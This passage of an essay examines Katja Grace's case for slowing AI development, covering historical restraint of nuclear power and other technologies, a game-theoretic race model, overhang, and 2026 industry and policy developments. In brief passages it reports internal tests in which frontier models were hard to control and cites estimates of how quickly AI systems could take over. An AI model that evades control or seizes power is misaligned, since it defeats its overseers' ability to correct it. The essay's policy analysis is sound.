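**Challenge trials** deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, so researchers needn't wait for people to catch a disease. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have saved more than a month. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate of one to eight months, which would have saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Korzekwa attributes the reluctance to run them partly to regulators being blamed when something they approve goes badly but getting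 little credit when it goes well. Challenge trials were rare but not forbidden, and researchers had run at least sixty between 1970 and 2018.

In all three cases it is unclear who would have collected the value. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, because the prize may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Pfizer, for example, would not obviously have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited the $10 billion Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI. A reader responding to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within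 a year and may break even a few years later.

The cases also don't show how often restraint succeeds. The project finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, and then picks promising examples of resistance. Estimating a rate would require a list of tempting technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them. The project's selection favors cases of restraint, though some are easy to miss because technologies that people abandoned early leave few traces. Three cases chosen for their outcome, plus a dozen or so more that nobody has investigated, establish only that restraint sometimes succeeds.

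### Objections from readers

Much of the criticism of Grace's post came from readers on LessWrong, a forum used by many people in AI safety. One objected to her example of easy coordination, that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anybody gains by eating it. She had argued that, likewise, if AI is likely enough to kill everyone, people need only understand this to leave it alone. The reader replied that developers decide whether to build an AI that is 1% better than the last, not whether to build the one that kills everyone. In the reader's view, each improvement usually benefits the developer, and nobody knows which step will be fatal. The reader added that even if 99 laboratories stopped in time, the hundredth could take the next step.

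This is a good reply to the sand example. It is weaker against Grace's proposal to halt certain kinds of work until they are safe, because people can set a limit well short of where anyone expects disaster. The biologists at Asilomar set such limits without knowing where the danger began. Setting them for AI is harder. Korzekwa notes that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. In the LessWrong discussion of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, one participant suggested review boards that use judgement instead of precise definitions, but admitted that the boards would still need to know what to look for.

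Other readers brought up gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It has obvious risks and, in their view, few benefits or powerful supporters, yet governments were still funding it just after a pandemic. These readers doubted that governments that couldn't stop this research would stop AI. Someone replied that the US government had already treated AI differently by cutting off China's supply of advanced chips, at considerable cost. That shows a government willing to restrain a rival, which is weak evidence that it would restrain itself.

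The most awkward objection was to the nuclear example, because countries held back useful reactors while the number of bombs grew. Grace calls nuclear non-proliferation impressive coordination, and compared with what people once feared it may be. But five states had the bomb before the treaty, about four have acquired it since, and the arsenals grew into the thousands. A similar pattern with AI would leave the world with military systems and without many of the benefits. This fits Korzekwa's doubt about who gains, since governments gave up electricity that would have helped many people a little, while several kept weapons that benefited the governments themselves.

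Korzekwa also argues that restraint as successful as the campaign against nuclear power would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most plants from being built prevents most of the harm.

### Obstruction without understanding

Grace tentatively expects that even badly aimed efforts to slow AI would slow it on balance. She is therefore not troubled by a fear that makes some people who worry about AI reluctant to involve regulators or the public, which is that they may misunderstand the danger and demand the wrong remedies. She argues that people have to understand something to speed it up, but that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident. Public dislike of genetic engineering, for example, held it back without people needing to know how it works.

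This looks sound as a prediction, and Heninger's work supports it. American nuclear regulation was clumsy but very effective. According to Korzekwa, it also did lasting damage to the technology, because companies that build fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply and safely. The cost of new reactors had been falling in the usual way until about 1970, when it began to rise.

Indiscriminate obstruction also stops good things. Korzekwa calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and Grace speaks of "probably-excessive caution". Much of the best evidence that societies can hold a technology back therefore comes from cases where doing so was probably a mistake.

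In a later LessWrong review, someone who had read the post in draft calls it one of the most important of 2022 and accepts most of its arguments. The reviewer thinks it was probably very influential, since slowing AI became a much more common goal at about the time it appeared. But the reviewer is uneasy, arguing that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success and that this ought to create a strong presumption against stopping any of it. The reviewer also argues that the complaints that win support against AI, about jobs, copyright, disinformation or romance, would apply to a large share of all technology. Allying with the people who make these complaints may be sensible, the reviewer thinks, but it is hard to do without taking on their beliefs.

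Grace could reply that she asks people to choose between technologies, not to oppose all of them, and that someone who rejects AI because they expect it to destroy the world is no more a Luddite than someone who refuses radioactive toothpaste. This answers the charge of hostility to progress. It doesn't help with the alliance, because an alliance whose members don't need to understand the danger can't be relied on to choose between technologies in this way.

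Local opposition to data centres in the United States is a partial test of Grace's view that people can get in AI's way without sharing her worries about extinction. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and pollution, which fits her view. The reviewer's fear also has some support, at least in how the other side sees things, because *The axis of US decline* lumps together opposition to data centres, AI and nuclear power.

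It is less certain whether this opposition will slow AI. American opposition to nuclear power also began with local fights, such as the one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and took years to become a national force. Meanwhile, companies can build in other towns or offer better terms. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology firms backing new nuclear plants to power their data centres, and warns that communities will refuse if they have to bear all the risks. A firm that paid for its own clean electricity and spared the local water supply would answer most of the complaints and could still train the same AI.

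## Whether slowing AI would help

Even a successful slowdown could do harm if it held back the wrong developers. Grace was partly answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who raised this worry in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those most easily shamed. At the time he thought those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that slowing them would give the lead to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. Heavy regulation could restrain every American firm, but it wouldn't bind China. He asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048.

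Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years might give researchers time to solve alignment.

### What kind of race it is

Grace answers by asking what game the developers are playing. Two sides each choose whether to build or pass. Building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anybody builds, there is some chance of doom, which costs each side ten. One side's average payoffs are then:

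| What happens | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, rival passes | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| You pass, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no chance of doom, this is an arms race. Each side does better by building, whatever the rival does, yet both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. With certain doom, neither side gains by building. At a 50% chance of doom, each side does best by passing if the rival passes (0 instead of −1) and building if the rival builds (−6 instead of −10). Both passing and both building are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

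Grace considers only these three cases, but her payoffs also determine the chance of doom, *p*, at which one kind of game turns into another. Against a rival who passes, building yields 9 − 20*p*, which beats passing only while *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and passing yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Building is therefore better below 45% whatever the rival does, passing is better above 90% whatever the rival does, and matching the rival is best in between.

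In practice, neither side knows what the other will do. At a 50% chance of doom, the same payoffs favor holding back only if a side is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. The game therefore supports mutual restraint far better than restraint by one side, and a reliable way to check on the rival would be very valuable.

The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. A larger loss from doom lowers the first threshold but not the second. If doom means a loss of 1,000 units, building stops being the automatic choice at a risk of about 0.9%, well below the 5% that the median AI researcher gives. But a side that expects the other to build regardless should still build at any risk up to 90%, because in Grace's game a second builder adds nothing to the risk of doom.

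That assumption is doubtful. Suppose instead that each builder brings a separate chance of doom. With Grace's original payoffs, the upper threshold falls from 90% to about 68%. If doom counts as a loss of 100 units, it falls to about 9%, and above that a side should hold back even when it is certain the rival will build. The case for one side holding back alone depends heavily on whether a second project makes the world more dangerous. Two careless projects are probably more dangerous than one, but a careful project that succeeds before a careless one may make the world safer, as Alexander hoped.

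The size of the gain from building AI first also matters. If a lone builder took only two units from the other side, the thresholds would fall to about 8% and 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity but his descendants don't rule the world, and that every developed country now has electricity. But he is writing about AI as "only" a normal transformative technology, and people who want to race often expect something much bigger.

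One reader thought it odd that Grace worked through payoffs without discussing the most obvious precedent, the atomic bomb. Its builders, who also feared that Germany was building one, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead. People in Grace's game would likewise go ahead if they thought the chance of doom was tiny or their rival was likely to build. The precedent is therefore a reason to doubt that some fear of catastrophe will be enough to stop anyone.

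Grace has kept to her position since. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argued that one side can win a conventional arms race by pulling ahead, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. The same year, in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case*, she discussed arms races and whether calls to slow down would mostly affect the most conscientious developers. In November 2024 she published the post "Winning the power to lose".

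Grace is more careful about the word "race" in the latest version of her argument, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She concedes that it is hard to deny there is a race when people say they are racing and are visibly going fast. Her claim is about incentives, namely that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". A reader replied that people confuse an arms race with a contest to be first across a finish line. If a self-improving AI would give its developer a decisive lead, being first is worth a great deal, and in the game a bigger prize raises both thresholds.

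### When holding back alone can pay

Grace's friends countered that racing seems worthwhile if there is a small chance of surviving an unaligned AI and the other side, whose values are slightly worse, will build one anyway. They reasoned that the whole future is at stake. Grace built a spreadsheet to check this argument.

In her first model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities raises the chance of building human-level AI first. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. Her example is meant to look like a world where you should race:

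- An unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of fixing a mediocre future in place.
- The rival puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- The rival has a 5% chance of ending up with a somewhat bad future even if its AI is aligned, while you would never make that mistake.
- Going from no safety work to full safety work cuts your chance of winning from 50% to zero.
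- The rival gets only half the benefit of your safety work.

In the model, the best choice is to do only safety work. Suppose that being halfway to full safety means an even chance that the AI is aligned. If you race, half the time you win with an unsafe AI and half the time the rival does. If you work only on safety, the rival always wins, but half the time its AI is safe. Both options carry a 50% chance that the rival wins with an unsafe AI, so that outcome doesn't affect the comparison. The difference is between your own unsafe win, which has a 14% chance of going badly, and the rival's safe win, which has a 5% chance. If doom counts as zero, safety work is better by about 4% of the value of the best outcome.

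In this case, one side benefits from restraint because it puts the effort saved on racing into research that the rival uses. A developer that simply stopped work would give the rival nothing. Grace's friends doubted that the rival would use the research, and the example doesn't show that it would. Grace claims only that varying many of the numbers within their plausible ranges can change the right choice, which is enough to make racing a poor default.

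How much a developer gives up by slowing also depends on how close the rival is. Alexander's made-up dates put China eight years behind OpenAI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer, but a one-year American pause could easily use it up.

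Slowing down would use up the American lead more slowly if Chinese developers depend on following the Americans. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander argued that China was pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, that the United States had about ten times as much computing power, and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. If those figures are right, safety rules wouldn't lose the United States the race. But rules that add so little to the cost would hardly slow AI down, so the argument doesn't show that a long pause would be safe for the American lead.

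Grace also questions who "we" are in these discussions. If only China is keeping the United States from slowing down, she argues, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and the Americans would agree. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred wrote back, and she found corresponding with them much like dealing with Americans. This is decent evidence that people on the two sides can talk to each other, though getting governments to make a deal is very different from getting researchers to answer a survey.

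### Overhang, and slowing now or later

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave two general reasons for scepticism in comments on a draft of Grace's post. One was overhang, where computing power and better algorithms build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends, which could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The other was a more specific form of Alexander's worry. Public pressure might lead to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building human-level AI. Those limits would restrict the companies with safety teams but not the ones that say they are just making powerful tools.

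The size of the overhang depends on what keeps growing during the pause. Later critics of the overhang argument noted that the AI boom has driven investment in chips, and even the restarting of nuclear plants to power data centres. A pause that reduced demand for chips would also slow their production, so fewer would accumulate. This objection is strongest for a pause by the whole industry, because if only the leading companies stop, the rest keep buying chips. It also doesn't address progress in algorithms. One reader guessed that banning training runs above $10 million would bring powerful AI slightly sooner, by pushing researchers away from scaling and towards better methods.

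Some people who wanted a slowdown thought 2022 was too early. One reader proposed laying the groundwork to slow down later, arguing that a year with advanced AI systems to study might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as a year without them. If that figure is right, losing more than about five weeks at the end would outweigh a year gained early, so even a modest overhang could cancel the benefit. The reader also expected companies and governments to be more willing to slow down once they had seen clear demonstrations of danger.

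One decent reply is that discarding bad theories and finding better ones can't be rushed, so early years may be more valuable than they seem. The other is that slowing down may get harder as more money and more of the economy come to depend on AI. Another reader pointed out that fossil fuels are hard to give up because they are entrenched, whereas governments could restrict genetically modified food while it was still new.

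Grace doesn't claim to settle whether slowing AI would help. She lists several reasons why going fast might be safer, including that steady progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead, but says each could turn out to favor either speed or delay. Her more general case for delay is that each year gives the world eight billion extra person-years in which to improve its chances, and only a tiny fraction has to be useful. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020. She also suspects that regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more than a year or two.

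If AI goes well, delaying it also delays its benefits. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, noted that more than 60 million people die every year and that aligned AI could prevent almost all of those deaths. If those deaths are the only harm from a year's delay, and only people alive today are counted, the delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would need the delay to remove less than a tenth of that risk, but for someone who puts it below 0.75%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

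People who wanted to save a slowdown for the late stages of AI development now have much less reason to wait. Researchers have very capable systems to study, and the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

### Who has to be persuaded

Shulman mainly objected that Grace assumed more agreement than existed. In his view, most policymakers and AI researchers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. They were also keener on those benefits, and more afraid of each other, than her payoffs assumed. He recalled that President Obama had asked scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and concluded that it described no immediate threat. Most companies were putting almost nothing into safety, so they were very unlikely to give up highly profitable work for it. Shulman thought it would be easier to get them to fund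 research that could demonstrate the danger, or to open their models to testing, and that stronger evidence had to come before a slowdown.

Grace was more hopeful about persuasion. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and a make-up artist had once given her a long rant about it. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she didn't have much evidence.

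The history of those companies counts against that guess. Astral Codex Ten says that people worried about AI safety helped found all three leading companies. Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, Elon Musk and Sam Altman presented OpenAI as a way to protect the world from AI, and safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They believed the technology was dangerous and concluded that they should build it first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that Bostrom's book partly motivated OpenAI's founding. The article also criticises the safety movement for working behind the scenes, which left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals.

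Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the matching game fairly well. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which critics cited in a public statement covered by The Next Web (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). By June it was arguing that humanity should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development if necessary, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. A company that feared doom but expected its rivals to build would do both, but so would one that wanted a reputation for caution without making sacrifices for it. Either way, a leader's conviction has not been enough to make one company stop alone. Grace's guess was about ten leaders convinced together, which has not been observed.

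Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Alexander had feared that pushing for a slowdown would turn AI researchers against the safety movement. Grace replied that many researchers share the worry, and that asking them not to endanger the world does not betray them. The Axios report supports her claim that many researchers are worried. It also supports Shulman's view of the order of events, since employees became alarmed after internal tests in which the models were hard to control.

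Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. This would slow deployment, but might not slow progress at all if the companies used the models for research.

Outside the companies, an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), suggests that Grace was right about how receptive Americans would be to slowing AI. Shulman had warned that support for expensive policies often falls sharply once a poll mentions the cost, and someone who ran such polls added that people tend to make up an opinion when they haven't thought about a subject. The AP-NORC poll is better evidence that the public would tolerate a slowdown than that it would demand one.

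Policymakers no longer ignore the subject. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models, according to Transformer. By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is slowing AI even by Brundage's strict definition. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the six to twelve months in which Christiano thinks AI systems could take over.

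A law like this would answer half of Alexander's objection, because it would bind careless American companies as well as careful ones. Answering the other half would require an agreement with China, which sounded really hard to him. When he said so to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.
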